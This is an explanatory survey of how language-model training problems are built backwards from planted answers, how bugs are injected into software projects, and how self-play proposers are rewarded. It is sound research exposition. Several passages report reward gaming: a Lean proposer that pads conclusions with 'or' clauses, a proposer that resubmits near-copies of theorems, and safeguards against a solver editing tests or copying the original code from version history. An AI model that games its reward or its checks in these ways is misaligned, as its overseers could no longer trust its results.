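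Yue and colleagues tested some models that had trained on grade-school and ordinary competition problems on harder ones from olympiads and the AIME. Here too, the base models overtook the trained models when both had enough attempts, which suggests that the benefits of training carry over to harder problems less than one might hope.

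## Building problems backwards from their answers

Filtering yields no training data from a problem if every attempt at it fails. Developers can get around this by choosing the answer first and constructing a problem from it. This requires an operation that is easy to carry out and hard to reverse.

Multiplying two primes is easier than recovering them from their product. A program can pick two primes, say 7,919 and 104,729, multiply them, and ask the solver to find them given only the product, 829,348,951. If the solver tries the primes in order as divisors, it needs a thousand divisions to reach 7,919, whereas the program needed one multiplication. The program can therefore write as many factoring problems as a developer wants without being able to factor. Smaller primes make easier problems, so the developer can choose a size at which the current solver sometimes succeeds.

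Differentiation works in the same way. The derivative of x·sin x is sin x + x·cos x, so a program that can differentiate can ask for

$$\int (\sin x + x\cos x)\,dx$$

and already knows an answer, x·sin x. Differentiation follows a few fixed rules, while a complete description of the standard algorithm for integration takes more than 100 pages. To check an attempt, the program differentiates it and compares the result with the function in the question. This check also accepts x·sin x + 7, and rightly so, because a constant disappears when differentiated.

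An answer chosen in advance like this is called a planted answer. It guarantees that the problem has a solution, whereas the proposer in the 2022 puzzle experiment could write puzzles that had none. A developer can also train the solver to imitate planted answers to problems it has never solved. However, a planted answer doesn't include the steps that lead to it. If the developer uses the problem for RLVR instead, the solver must still solve it sometimes to learn from it.

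### Integrals built in three ways

*Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics* (Lample and Charton, 2019) made the method prominent in symbolic mathematics. Their generator builds a random expression from x, small whole numbers, the four arithmetic operations and 15 functions such as sine and logarithm, then differentiates it. The derivative becomes the integration problem, and the original expression is the answer. Lample and Charton made 40 million of these pairs and trained a small network to write the integral one symbol at a time.

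They also built 20 million pairs forwards. For these, they wrote random functions, passed them to SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics, and kept the ones it could integrate. A third method used integration by parts to obtain new integrals from known ones. If F and G are functions with derivatives f and g, then

$$\int Fg = FG - \int fG$$

For example, with F = x and G = sin x, the right-hand side requires only the integral of sin x, which is −cos x. The formula then gives x·sin x + cos x as the integral of x·cos x. This method produced another 20 million pairs without using SymPy.

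The network trained on backward pairs solved 99.7% of new backward problems when allowed up to 50 guesses per problem. On a sample of 500 such problems, a network trained for integration solved 99.6%, while the commercial program Mathematica solved 84.0% with a limit of 30 seconds per problem. The comparison favours the network because the test problems came from the same generator as its training data. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions*, a 2023 paper on the same task, objects that the training and test expressions are far too similar.

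### Hiding the answer

A constructed problem can reveal its answer. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, give the example of a polynomial built from the roots 3, 5 and 7. If the problem is written as 2(X² + 1)(X − 3)(X − 5)(X − 7), the solver can read the roots from the factors. If the generator multiplies everything out, the problem becomes 2X⁵ − 30X⁴ + 144X³ − 240X² + 142X − 210, and the solver has to work them out. Other clues are less obvious. If the factoring program happened to choose 10,007 and 10,009, their product, 100,160,063, would be one less than 10,008², and a solver that noticed this could find both factors immediately.

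Alfarano and colleagues were working on an open problem about dynamical systems, which are sets of equations for how quantities change over time. A system is stable if it stays close to its resting point whenever it starts close enough. Aleksandr Lyapunov showed in 1892 that a system is stable if it has a function V that behaves like energy. V must be zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, must grow without limit far away, and must never increase as the system moves. If f(x) is the direction and speed of motion at point x, the last condition is

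$$\nabla V(x)\cdot f(x)\le 0$$

where the gradient ∇V points in the direction in which V rises fastest. There is no known general method for finding V from f. Going the other way takes five steps, shown here for two variables, x and y:

1. Choose a random V with its minimum at the resting point, such as x² + y². Its gradient is (2x, 2y).
2. Start with motion straight downhill, which is (−2x, −2y).
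3. Multiply each component by a random function that is never negative. (This example uses 1.)
4. Add random multiples of directions at right angles to the gradient, since moving in those directions does not change V. One choice is x·(−y, x), or (−xy, x²).
5. Simplify the equations to remove traces of the construction.

In the resulting system, x changes at the rate −2x − xy and y at the rate −2y + x². Multiplying each rate by the matching component of V's gradient and adding the products gives −4x² − 4y², which is never positive, so V meets the condition. Without steps 3 and 4, the solver could recover V by ordinary integration. The researchers also avoided a standard method for finding perpendicular directions because it divides by the gradient's length, which would have remained visible in the equations.

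The planted V is rarely the only right answer. If x changes at the rate −x and y at the rate −y, then ax² + by² works for every positive a and b. Comparing answers with the planted one would therefore reject many correct functions. Alfarano and colleagues instead used software that tries to prove that the model's function meets the conditions. They tested two such tools on planted functions, which were correct by construction. With a one-hour limit per function, the tools timed out on 5.9% and 4.7% of them, but neither marked any of them as incorrect. The researchers counted timeouts as failures, so the reported accuracies may be too low.

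The researchers' best model found a valid function for 10.1% of random polynomial systems with two to five equations, compared with 2.1% for the best existing tool. Nobody knows how many of the remaining systems have one. The researchers then returned to filtering by adding 1,000 of a model's verified solutions to its training data. Continued training on the expanded data raised its success rate on new random systems of this type from 9.6% to 11.9%.

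### A skewed sample

Building problems backwards also changes which problems are common. In Lample and Charton's data, backward problems average 70 symbols and their answers average 21, while forward problems average 19 symbols and their answers average 50. A model trained only on backward pairs learns that integrating makes an expression shorter, which is often false. For example, the integral of x³·sin x is −x³·cos x + 3x²·sin x + 6x·cos x − 6·sin x, which a random generator would almost never produce.

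The table gives accuracy with 50 guesses per problem. The Lyapunov rows are for polynomial systems.

| Task | Training problems | Tested on the same direction | Tested on the other direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | Backward | 99.7% | 27.5% |
| Integration | Forward | 96.2% | 17.2% |
| Integration | Backward and by parts | 99.7% | 56.1% |
| Lyapunov functions | Backward | 100% | 73% |
| Lyapunov functions | Forward | 88% | 10% |
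| Lyapunov functions | Backward, plus 300 forward | 99% | 83% |

The forward problems are also a biased sample, because they include only problems that existing software can solve. A model trained on all three types of integration pair reached 94.3% on forward problems. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* questions whether such a mixture removes the overfitting or only teaches the model each generator's patterns.

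Alfarano and colleagues argue that a model that had only learned to undo the construction would score close to zero on forward problems. A score of 73% makes that unlikely, though the model may still rely partly on undoing the construction. The 300 forward examples they added as a remedy made up only 0.03% of the training set and came from an easier, related task in which V may be zero away from the resting point. Adding them raised accuracy on that task from 35% to 89%.

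Planting also favours problems that have many answers. If we choose a random subset of the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and use its sum as the target of a subset-sum problem, the target 5 appears twice as often as 10, because 5 can come from 1 and 4 or from 2 and 3, while 10 can come only from the whole list. When every subset is equally likely, a target with m solutions appears m times as often as a target with one. Every solvable target can appear, but those with the fewest solutions, which are the hardest to solve by random guessing, appear least often.

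There is no equivalent way to plant a "no", such as a target that no subset reaches. Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, prove a general limit for NP-hard yes-or-no problems. If NP differs from co-NP, as most theorists believe, no polynomial-time generator can produce every instance with its correct label, and the instances it does produce form an easier problem. If one could produce them all, its random choices would be a short certificate for every "no", because anyone could rerun the generator with those choices and confirm the label. Such certificates cannot exist for every "no" if NP differs from co-NP.

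Yehuda and colleagues also show how this bias can mislead researchers. They trained a network to decide whether the results of one database query always include those of another. A theorem prover labelled a small set of examples, and a program then rewrote each one 99 times in ways that preserved its label. The network scored 94.2% on test problems made by the same procedure but did worse on two sets that a solver had labelled directly.

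Optimisation problems pose a similar difficulty, because a random route through some towns is not necessarily the shortest one. A generator could place the towns on a circle and plant the route that runs around it, but then every problem would have the same easy solution. Planting answers also helps little when someone already has a particular question to solve. A program can apply valid proof steps at random and see which theorem they prove, but it is very unlikely to prove the Riemann hypothesis this way.

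### Running a program to get the answer

A programming language supplies a large stock of forward operations, because any program can serve as one. Consider this function, in which `%` gives the remainder after division:

```python
def f(n):
    return n * n % 1009
```

The interpreter runs `f` on 123 and gets 1003. A developer can then ask the solver to predict that output, as in the *Absolute Zero* task described in the first section. The same run also supplies an inversion task, in which the solver is given `f` and the output 1003 and must find an input that produces it. The checker runs `f` on the solver's answer, so it accepts any input that produces 1003, including 886, which a comparison with the original 123 would reject. *Absolute Zero* also includes inversion tasks.

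Only inversion depends on an operation that is hard to reverse, and the difficulty varies with the program. A generator could start from 124653 and produce the puzzle `c + 50000 == 174653`, which anyone can solve by subtraction. Cryptographers, by contrast, design hash functions so that finding an input for a given output is practically impossible. The program must also give the same output every time, so it cannot depend on the clock or on random numbers.

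In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Yuxiang Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out a limit to what such tasks can teach. A person who interacted only with a Python interpreter could learn every detail of the language, but not what real software projects contain.

### Breaking software that works

A working software project is a planted answer. If a program damages the code, the solver's task is to repair it, and the project's tests can check the repair. *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) is a pipeline that does this for Python projects. It changes the code, runs the tests, and keeps the change only if at least one previously passing test fails. A language model then describes the fault in the style of a user's report. The solver receives the broken project and the report, but not the original code.

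About half of the changes broke a test, which left 50,137 tasks from 128 projects. The collection cost $1,360 and took one researcher about 20 hours of manual work. Collecting real bugs is much slower because each may need its own version of the project with its own installation.

Yang and colleagues compared four ways of creating bugs. For each, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 507 successful repairs by a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They tested each fine-tuned model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that people have checked for solvability. Weak tests remain a concern in such benchmarks.

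| How the bug arises | Changes that broke a test | Median lines changed | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model inserts a bug on request | 56.0% | 3 | 5.7% |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 24 | 8.8% |
| A program alters the code by fixed rules | 40.2% | 5 | 8.6% |
| A model undoes a past improvement to the project | 33.8% | 14 | 9.2% |

The last three scores are too close to rank, since each has an uncertainty of nearly two points. But asking a model for a bug was clearly the worst method, even though it broke tests most often. When a model rewrites a function, the goal is correct code, so the bugs are unintentional.

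The original code shows the repaired project, but not how a programmer would find the fault. For their main result, Yang and colleagues therefore had Claude attempt 8,686 of the tasks, and it succeeded in 36% of its 17,906 attempts. They kept 5,016 of the successful attempts, limiting each task to three because too many solutions to easy tasks made the trained model worse. Training on these attempts raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 6.8% to 40.2%.

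Wei and colleagues went further and had one model both insert the bugs and repair them, without a stronger teacher. The model receives only a project with its required software installed, and has to work out how to run the tests. As the proposer, it damages the code and then deletes or weakens some of the tests that would reveal the damage, since existing tests often miss real bugs. As the solver, it sees the damaged project and the test changes in reverse, which show what the repaired code must do.

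Their task gate checks that the tests pass on the original code, that a minimum number fail once the bug is in place, and that weakening the tests hides some of those failures. The gate also restores each damaged file on its own. If this doesn't make at least one failing test pass, the damage to that file was unnecessary and the gate rejects the whole bug. Before the solver starts, the system deletes the project's version history so that the solver can't copy the original code from it. After the solver finishes, the system restores the test files so that the solver gains nothing by editing them.

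When prompted only to introduce a bug, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Training worked better when the model was told to remove substantial pieces of code, and best when it was sometimes told to reverse past changes to the project instead. The system also turned failed repairs into new tasks, because each one left behind a bug that the model had produced while trying to write correct code.

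Training raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro. Throughout training, it scored higher than a version trained on the same projects with human-written issue descriptions and existing tests. The benchmarks describe problems in ordinary English, which the self-play tasks never did, so at least some of the skill carried over to a new format. Training only on bugs saved from earlier self-play worked less well than continuing to create new ones.

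### Do injected bugs resemble real ones?

The evidence on this is mixed. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, a 2026 paper on collecting real software tasks, reports a controlled comparison between SWE-smith and SWE-Gym, a set of about 2,400 real issues. With the same training procedure, SWE-smith gave slightly worse results, even though it has many more tasks. The paper concludes that real data is inherently more effective, but the comparison is weak support for this because the gap is small and the datasets also differ in their projects and issue descriptions.

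Yang and colleagues had found the opposite. With about 500 successful attempts, their model scored 28.2%, roughly eight points more than an earlier model trained on a similar number of SWE-Gym attempts. But the two models used different software for navigating and editing code, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bugs either. Wei and colleagues' comparison is better controlled, since both versions used the same projects and training settings. The version with self-made tasks did better, but it also kept adapting its tasks to the model, so its advantage doesn't show that an injected bug is as good as a real one.

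### Doing without the tests

All of these software methods run tests, so they only work on projects that have good ones. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) ask whether tests are necessary. They also start from an answer, but theirs is an untested change to working code.

The process uses a teacher model twice. First, the teacher receives a vague prompt saying that there is a certain type of bug related to a randomly chosen function, whether or not there is one. It explores the project and makes some change, P₁, which may be a fix or just a tidier version of the code. The teacher then writes a description of that change. In the second attempt, it sees only the description and the original project, and tries to reproduce the change. If the result is P₂, the check is

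$$r=\frac{|P_2\cap P_1|}{|P_1|}$$

which is the share of the lines in P₁ that also appear in P₂. If P₁ has eight changed lines and P₂ contains six of them, r is 0.75. This check is quick and works on any project, but it compares the answer with a single planted one. It can miss a correct change written differently, and it can give a high score to a change with one fatal mistake.

A 32-billion-parameter model trained on these attempts scored 49.5% on SWE-bench Verified with a limit of 32,000 tokens per attempt, up from 24.4% before training. Its teacher scored 60.8%. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the trained model reached 54.2%. Shen and colleagues report that overtaking earlier fully open systems costs about $2,000, including training. They estimate that their method is 26 times cheaper than reinforcement learning and 57 times cheaper than SWE-smith at equal performance.

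The first figure comes from a comparison with SkyRL-Agent, a system that cost $9,202 to train and scored 39.4%. A curve fitted to SERA's results predicts the same score for $352. The saving over SWE-smith comes partly from dropping the tests and partly from the choice of teacher. SERA usually uses open models that are cheap to run, and one of them is also a better teacher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which SWE-smith used. With Claude as the teacher for both methods and the same number of examples, SERA scored 30.0% and SWE-smith 25.3%. Changing SERA's teacher to the open model GLM-4.5-Air raised its score to 38.5% with about as many examples, a larger gain than changing the method gave.

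To test how much verification matters, Shen and colleagues trained models on attempts selected with different minimum values of r, from 0 (no check) to 1 (every line reproduced). With up to 7,400 examples, scores were similar at every level, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.066). But each condition had only three training runs, and the researchers estimate that such an experiment cannot reliably detect differences smaller than two or three points. Even the strictest level only required the teacher to reproduce its own change, which had not been tested. The experiment therefore shows that filtering by line overlap made little difference, but it doesn't show whether filtering by running tests would.

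Their explanation is that even a wrong attempt can demonstrate useful skills, such as finding the relevant file and turning a request into an edit. This fits Yuan and colleagues' finding that training only on wrong solutions can improve a student model's mathematics. In both cases the student imitated a teacher that already had the skill. Shen and colleagues expect that correct code may become necessary once a model has learned these basics, and that reinforcement learning may be the only way to improve when no stronger teacher exists.

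## Choosing which problems to pose in a self-play loop

A problem with a planted answer or an inserted bug can be valid but still too easy, too hard or nearly identical to many others. The proposer in a self-play loop keeps writing problems throughout training, so developers need a way to steer it toward useful ones.

### What a pass rate can show

Most methods start from the solver's pass rate. Under the group-relative update from the first section, the solver learns only from differences between the attempts in a group. If each attempt passes with probability p, the chance that all G attempts in a group get the same verdict is

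$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

as *Explorer-Zero* sets out. For groups of eight, this chance is 0.8% at a pass rate of 0.5, 10% at 0.25, 43% at 0.1 and 85% at 0.02. At a pass rate of 0 or 1 it is 100%, so every advantage is zero and the problem teaches nothing. Larger groups help when the pass rate is low but above zero, though they soon become expensive.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao and colleagues turned this idea into a reward for the proposer. The solver makes several attempts at each new problem, and if p̂ is the share that pass, the proposer receives

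$$r_{\text{propose}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \hat p=0 \text{ or } \hat p=1\\ 1-\hat p & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An invalid proposal, such as a program that crashes, gets −1. The table compares the proposer's reward with the average size of the solver's advantages under the group-relative update, which is 2√(p̂(1 − p̂)).

| Pass rate | Proposer's reward | Average size of the solver's advantages |
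|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Problems with pass rates of 0.25 and 0.75 initially have equally strong effects on the solver, but the proposer's reward is three times as large for the harder one. One argument for this is that the solver has more room to improve on the harder problem before the problem becomes useless for training.

The reward also depends on luck, because p̂ comes from a small number of attempts. For a problem with a true pass rate of p, the expected reward from n attempts is (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ. With eight attempts, the number *CompassPlay* uses in the same setup, the expected reward is highest at a true pass rate of about 26%. Harder problems give a larger reward when an attempt succeeds, but all eight attempts fail often enough to lower the average. A problem with a 2% pass rate gets a reward of 0.875 about one time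 in seven and almost always zero otherwise.

*Absolute Zero* compares each reward with the average for the same role and type of task instead of using the group-relative update, so even a failed attempt at an impossible problem changes the solver a little. These changes are only noise, because nothing the solver does can raise its expected reward on such a problem.

### Absolute Zero's tasks and results

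In *Absolute Zero*, one model both poses and solves the tasks. Each task starts from a program, an input and the resulting output, and hides one of the three. Zhao and colleagues call the task deduction when the solver must predict the output, abduction when it must find an input that produces a given output, and induction when it must write a program from examples of inputs and outputs.

For an induction task, the proposer takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a short description, and the interpreter computes the outputs. The solver sees the description and half of the input-output pairs, and must write a program that also gives the right outputs for the hidden half. A program that merely lists the visible pairs therefore fails. The description is needed because infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples.

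To encourage variety, the proposer's prompt for deduction and abduction includes several earlier problems and an instruction to produce something different. The collection of problems began with a single program that returned its input unchanged.

Zhao and colleagues trained several models this way. The table compares their best 7-billion-parameter model, which started from the code model Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, with models that other groups trained on problems supplied by people. It gives average scores on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks.

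| Model | Supplied problems | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder model before self-play | – | 56.6% | 23.9% |
| Coder model after *Absolute Zero* | 0 | 61.6% | 39.1% |
| Best rival on code | 12,000 | 61.3% | 33.5% |
| Best rival on the two averages combined | 57,000 | 55.6% | 41.6% |
| Best rival on mathematics | 484,000 | 37.2% | 45.8% |

The claim that the system beat models trained on human data is based on the average of the code and mathematics scores, where it leads by 1.8 points (50.4% to 48.6%). It leads by only 0.3 points on code, and several rivals score higher on mathematics. The result is still impressive for a model that practised only on programs it had written itself.

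The 15-point rise in mathematics is the most surprising result, because none of the training problems were mathematics problems. Zhao and colleagues contrast it with six models trained by reinforcement learning on supplied coding problems, whose mathematics scores rose by an average of 0.65 points. However, four of those six started from a version of Qwen2.5-7B already tuned to follow instructions, which scored 37.0% on mathematics before any further training. The two that started from the coder model gained 3.6 and 4.6 points. Self-play therefore improved mathematics much more from the same starting point, but it left the coder model only two points above the instruction-tuned model's initial score. Part of the gain may come from learning to reason step by step and give answers in the expected form.

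Larger coder models gained more. The combined average rose by 5.7 points for the model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for the one with 7 billion and 13.2 for the one with 14 billion. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained only 3.2.

The proposer's reward seems to have contributed little to these gains. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver role of the general Qwen2.5-7B model, the combined average was 45.4%, compared with 46.8% for the full system and 39.8% before training. The average was lower when they instead removed the earlier problems from the proposer's prompt (43.8%) or trained on deduction alone (43.3%).

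A rerun in *CompassPlay* supports this. With the coder model and a somewhat different set of benchmarks, training with *Absolute Zero*'s reward scored 47.7% on mathematics, averaged over three runs, while a single run that trained only the solver scored 48.0%. On code, training with the reward scored 1.9 points higher.

### Propose, Solve, Verify

In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, Wilf and colleagues use pass rates without any proposer reward. The proposer's weights never change, and information about the solver reaches it only through the prompt. Each problem is a formal specification for a Rust program, and Verus checks the solver's program and proof code against it. A round has four steps:

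1. The solver makes ten attempts at every specification collected so far.
2. Its pass rate puts each specification in a band. A rate of at least 0.8 counts as easy, 0.2 up to 0.8 as medium, anything above 0 but below 0.2 as hard, and 0 as impossible.
3. The researchers fine-tune the original model on the accepted programs.
4. The proposer receives 12 specifications with their labels, three from each band, and writes a new one at a requested difficulty. A quarter of the requests go to each band.

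With ten attempts, "hard" means exactly one success. Before the next round, the system removes duplicate specifications and those that Verus cannot process. Only 47.7% of the distinct specifications were valid, so keeping the invalid ones would have roughly doubled the computation used for attempts.

The researchers chose rejection fine-tuning because Verus is sound but not complete. This choice also makes easy problems less wasteful, since a problem that the solver always passes still adds an example to the training set. Problems that it never passes add nothing.

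The solver was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. The main set has 274 problems translated from Dafny, another language for verified programming, and the loop also started from these problems. The other two sets are verified versions of MBPP and HumanEval, which this model had not practised on. The table gives pass@1.

| Method | Main set | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with 50 examples, no training | 24.1% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
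| Training without new problems | 34.5% | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| *Propose, Solve, Verify* | 65.6% | 25.3% | 16.2% |
| Without verification of answers | 31.8% | 11.3% | 7.8% |
| Without difficulty labels | 60.2% | 23.0% | 13.8% |
| Without varied examples in the prompt | 55.0% | 20.3% | 14.3% |

New problems almost doubled the score on the main set, but only when Verus filtered the answers. Training on every answer gave a slightly lower score than training without new problems. The model had practised on the main-set specifications, although it learned only from its own programs, not from human-written solutions. The other two columns are therefore better evidence of general skill, and the gains there were smaller in points but still substantial.

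Wilf and colleagues also report that their method improves pass@1 "by up to 9.6x". This figure comes from a different experiment, in which the loop started from the 78 MBPP problems and the researchers tested it on the same problems. Self-play reached 36.8%, compared with 3.8% for training without new problems. Prompting an untrained model with 50 examples achieved 6.5%, so the gain over prompting is 5.7-fold. Training without new problems probably did worse than prompting because it had too little to learn from, since even the prompted model solved only about 19 of the 78 problems in ten attempts.

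Variety mattered more than difficulty. Removing the difficulty labels from the prompt lowered the score on the main set by 5.5 points, while using the same examples in every prompt lowered it by 10.7. The fixed examples made the proposer repeat itself, so only 29% of its specifications were unique, compared with 45% when the examples changed. The full method produced two and a half times as many unique problems as the version with fixed examples.

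The labels may have helped less because the proposer was poor at writing problems of a requested difficulty. The solver's average pass rate was 0.55 on problems meant to be easy, 0.45 on medium ones and 0.36 on hard ones. These averages are in the right order, but pass rates varied widely within each group. For the supposedly easy problems, the standard deviation was 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.50 possible with that average, so most of them must have been problems the solver either nearly always passed or nearly always failed.

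Scores kept rising as the researchers generated more problems, from 59.5% on the main set with 4,000 problems per round to 74.3% with 32,000. Spreading a fixed number of problems over several rounds also helped. A thousand new problems produced a score of 21.0% when generated in one round and 42.3% when spread over five. Later rounds can adapt the problems to the solver, but they also give an improved solver another chance at the old ones, and this experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

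### Hard but useless problems

A pass rate shows how often the solver fails but not why. Suppose a solver succeeds on one attempt in four at each of two problems. One requires a technique the solver is just beginning to use. The other asks for the output of a program that multiplies a dozen four-digit numbers, and the solver knows what to do but usually makes an arithmetic error. A reward based on pass rate is the same for both, and a proposer can produce endless problems of the second kind by changing the numbers.

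*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline in Lean, where the checker was not at fault. In one experiment, the proposer wrote problems related to theorems that the solver had not yet proved, and was rewarded only according to the solver's pass rate. After about four million model outputs, it increasingly wrote statements whose conclusions were long chains of clauses joined by "or". Eventually more than 80% of its problems had this form, compared with less than 10% of the original theorems, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long as those of the original theorems.

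To prove "A or B or C", a solver needs to prove only one of the three, but it has to find one that is provable. Adding alternatives therefore easily adjusts the difficulty without new mathematics, which may be why the proposer settled on it. The solver had many more provable problems to train on than under the researchers' full method, but it proved fewer of the original theorems.

The solver's training can cause a different failure. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with CISPO, a group-based algorithm, its attempts at any one problem became nearly identical. Pass rates clustered at 0 and 1, where the proposer gets no reward, and self-play did no better than training on the theorems alone. They avoided this by training only on correct proofs of problems with a pass rate of 0.5 or less, which kept the solver's attempts varied.

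### Aiming at theorems the solver cannot prove

STP (2025), by Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma, was an earlier attempt at self-play in theorem proving. Its proposer builds new conjectures from theorems that the solver has already proved, and the solver's results guide which conjectures it writes next. According to Wilf and colleagues, STP uses a pass-rate threshold of 0.25, close to their own 0.2. Bailey and colleagues compared STP with their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, which began to outperform it after about a million model outputs. Dong and Ma also co-wrote the Self-Guided Self-Play paper, so the comparison is unlikely to misrepresent STP.

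Self-Guided Self-Play starts from the theorems that remain unproved. For each of them, the proposer writes one simpler, related problem. A third copy of the model, the Guide, then gives the problem a score between 0 and 1. It favours problems that are relevant to the unproved theorem and have a simple conclusion and no redundant assumptions. The proposer's reward is

$$R=(1-s)\times\text{Guide score}$$

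where s is the solver's pass rate. The reward is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in its batch. A convoluted problem with a pass rate of 1/8 and a Guide score of 0.2 earns 0.175, while a clean one with a pass rate of 1/2 and a score of 0.9 earns 0.45.

The Guide is a language model that judges problems, but Lean still decides whether a proof is correct. If the Guide misjudges a problem, the solver may waste time on a dull exercise but will not be trained on a false proof. The researchers wrote the Guide's instructions after running a long trial and reading the resulting problems, and told it to mark down the faults they had noticed. It may therefore miss faults that did not appear in the trial.

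Bailey and colleagues ran self-play on a fixed set of 3,323 theorems using DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained to write Lean proofs. The solver attempted each theorem eight times per round for more than 230 rounds. A curve fitted to the number of theorems proved at least once levels off about 7% higher than one fitted to ordinary reinforcement learning on the same theorems. Self-play solved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary training never solved in four million outputs, but it took eight million outputs to do so.

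The 7-billion-parameter model also overtook a 671-billion-parameter model from the same family. The larger model had only four attempts at each theorem, while the smaller one needed 6.3 million outputs to pass it, or about 1,900 per theorem, including the work on invented problems. The result shows that long self-play can find many proofs, but it doesn't show that the smaller model is the better prover.

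The solver was still improving late in the run, whereas gains in most earlier self-play experiments ended much sooner. The Guide contributed little to this. The fitted limit was 67.1% with it and 65.5% without it, and the researchers advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. Writing problems for particular unproved theorems mattered more. When the researchers removed both this feature and the Guide, self-play did no better than ordinary training. An untrained proposer that wrote for unproved theorems helped, but less than a trained one, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the untrained proposer could write.

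GASP (2026), by Jana and colleagues, applies a related idea to code, using hard problems as "goalposts" to guide the proposer. Bailey and colleagues list it among the systems that reward the proposer based only on the solver's pass rate. If so, the goalposts influence what the proposer writes about, but the reward doesn't discourage contrived problems of the right difficulty.

### Rewarding what a problem teaches

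The most direct way to find out whether a problem is useful is to train on it and see what improves. SOAR (2026), by Sundaram and colleagues, trains a copy of the solver on a group of new problems, tests the copy on a reference set and rewards the proposer for the gain. This method takes a lot of compute. When *CompassPlay* reimplemented it, each step required 16 short training runs, and just 20 steps took 109 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor).

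*CompassPlay* estimates the benefit without the extra training. When a model trains on an example, the gradient of its loss determines how each weight should change. Let g be the gradient for a verified solution to the proposed problem, and g_ref the average gradient for a set of reference problems that represent the desired skill. A small training step of size η on the proposed problem changes the reference loss to

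$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta-\eta g)\approx\mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(\theta)-\eta\,(g\cdot g_{\text{ref}})$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, training on the new problem should also improve performance on the reference problems. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$r=\frac{g\cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\|g\|\,\|g_{\text{ref}}\|}$$

For a model with only two weights and a reference gradient of (1, 0), a problem with gradient (3, 4) scores 0.6 and one with gradient (−4, 3) scores −0.8, even if both have a pass rate of 25%. Dividing by the gradients' lengths keeps the proposer from earning more just by finding problems with large gradients. Only problems with a pass rate between 0 and 1 are eligible.

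The first test used *Absolute Zero*'s tasks and the 7-billion-parameter coder model, with 32 mathematics problems and their solutions as the reference set. After 200 steps, training with this reward scored 1.5 points higher on code and 2.7 points higher on mathematics than training with *Absolute Zero*'s reward, averaged over three runs and the last quarter of training. Treating the runs as independent, the lead was about 3.5 times its standard error on code but only about 1.5 times on mathematics. The reference problems came from the same collection as one of the mathematics benchmarks, so this loop benefited from human data that *Absolute Zero* did not use.

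Computing the gradients increased the compute for a run from 71 to 95 GPU-hours. With compute held equal at 69 hours, *CompassPlay* led by 1.0 point on code and 0.7 on mathematics, but at 40 hours it was behind on both. Its advantage appeared late in training, and the experiment ended at 200 steps, too soon to show how long the advantage would last.

The second test used Lean and 3,323 theorems from Bailey and colleagues. The proposer saw a theorem that the solver had already proved, and the gradient of that proof served as the reference. The proposer could match this gradient most easily by submitting the same theorem again. By the 75th round, 96% of the eligible problems were close copies of the theorem in the prompt, many with only the names changed. Lean accepted their proofs because they were valid.

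To discourage copying, *CompassPlay* multiplies the reward by a novelty factor, which falls to zero when the new statement contains exactly the same tokens as the original. Close copies then stayed below 0.5% of eligible problems from round 60 to round 150. A proposer rewarded only for novelty did worse than one rewarded for difficulty.

After 150 rounds, the method had solved 2,031 theorems with both factors and 2,010 with the difficulty reward. With both factors, it needed 40% fewer GPU-hours to reach 2,010. Progress was slow by then, so a lead of only 21 theorems corresponded to a large saving in time. Each version was run only once, and a gap of this size could be due to chance.

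In a narrower field, developers can specify what makes a problem substantial. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* rewards the proposer for the structure of an optimisation problem, such as how many variables it actually uses and how many constraints share variables. The system bases its structural targets on problems that are moderately difficult for the current solver. It did better with this reward than with one based on pass rates. However, the scoring relies on expert knowledge of optimisation and would not carry over to other kinds of problem.

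### Long tasks

When tasks take dozens of steps, a proposer may be unable to predict which ones are possible without trying them, and a solver that fails at the last step gets the same reward as one that fails at the first. *Explorer-Zero* addresses both problems. Its proposer first explores an environment, such as a simulated household or a set of phone apps, then chooses a task and carries it out. It can mark subtasks along the way, and the system saves the environment's state after each one. For example, a proposer might find a mug, wash it and put it in a cupboard, leaving two intermediate states and a final one for the system to compare with the solver's results.

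For a valid task, the proposer's reward is

$$R=1-|2\hat p-1|+w_{\text{sub}}K+w_{\text{div}}D$$

where p̂ is the solver's pass rate, K is the number of distinct subtasks, D is the number of different kinds of action that the proposer took, and the two w's are fixed weights. The difficulty part is highest at a pass rate of 0.5, while *Absolute Zero*'s reward favours harder problems. Rewarding subtasks could encourage padding, and their average number did rise from about 0.8 to 2.3 during training. But in the phone-app environment the proposer's sequences were about as long as those from a version without subtasks, and a larger share of the steps contributed to the final result.

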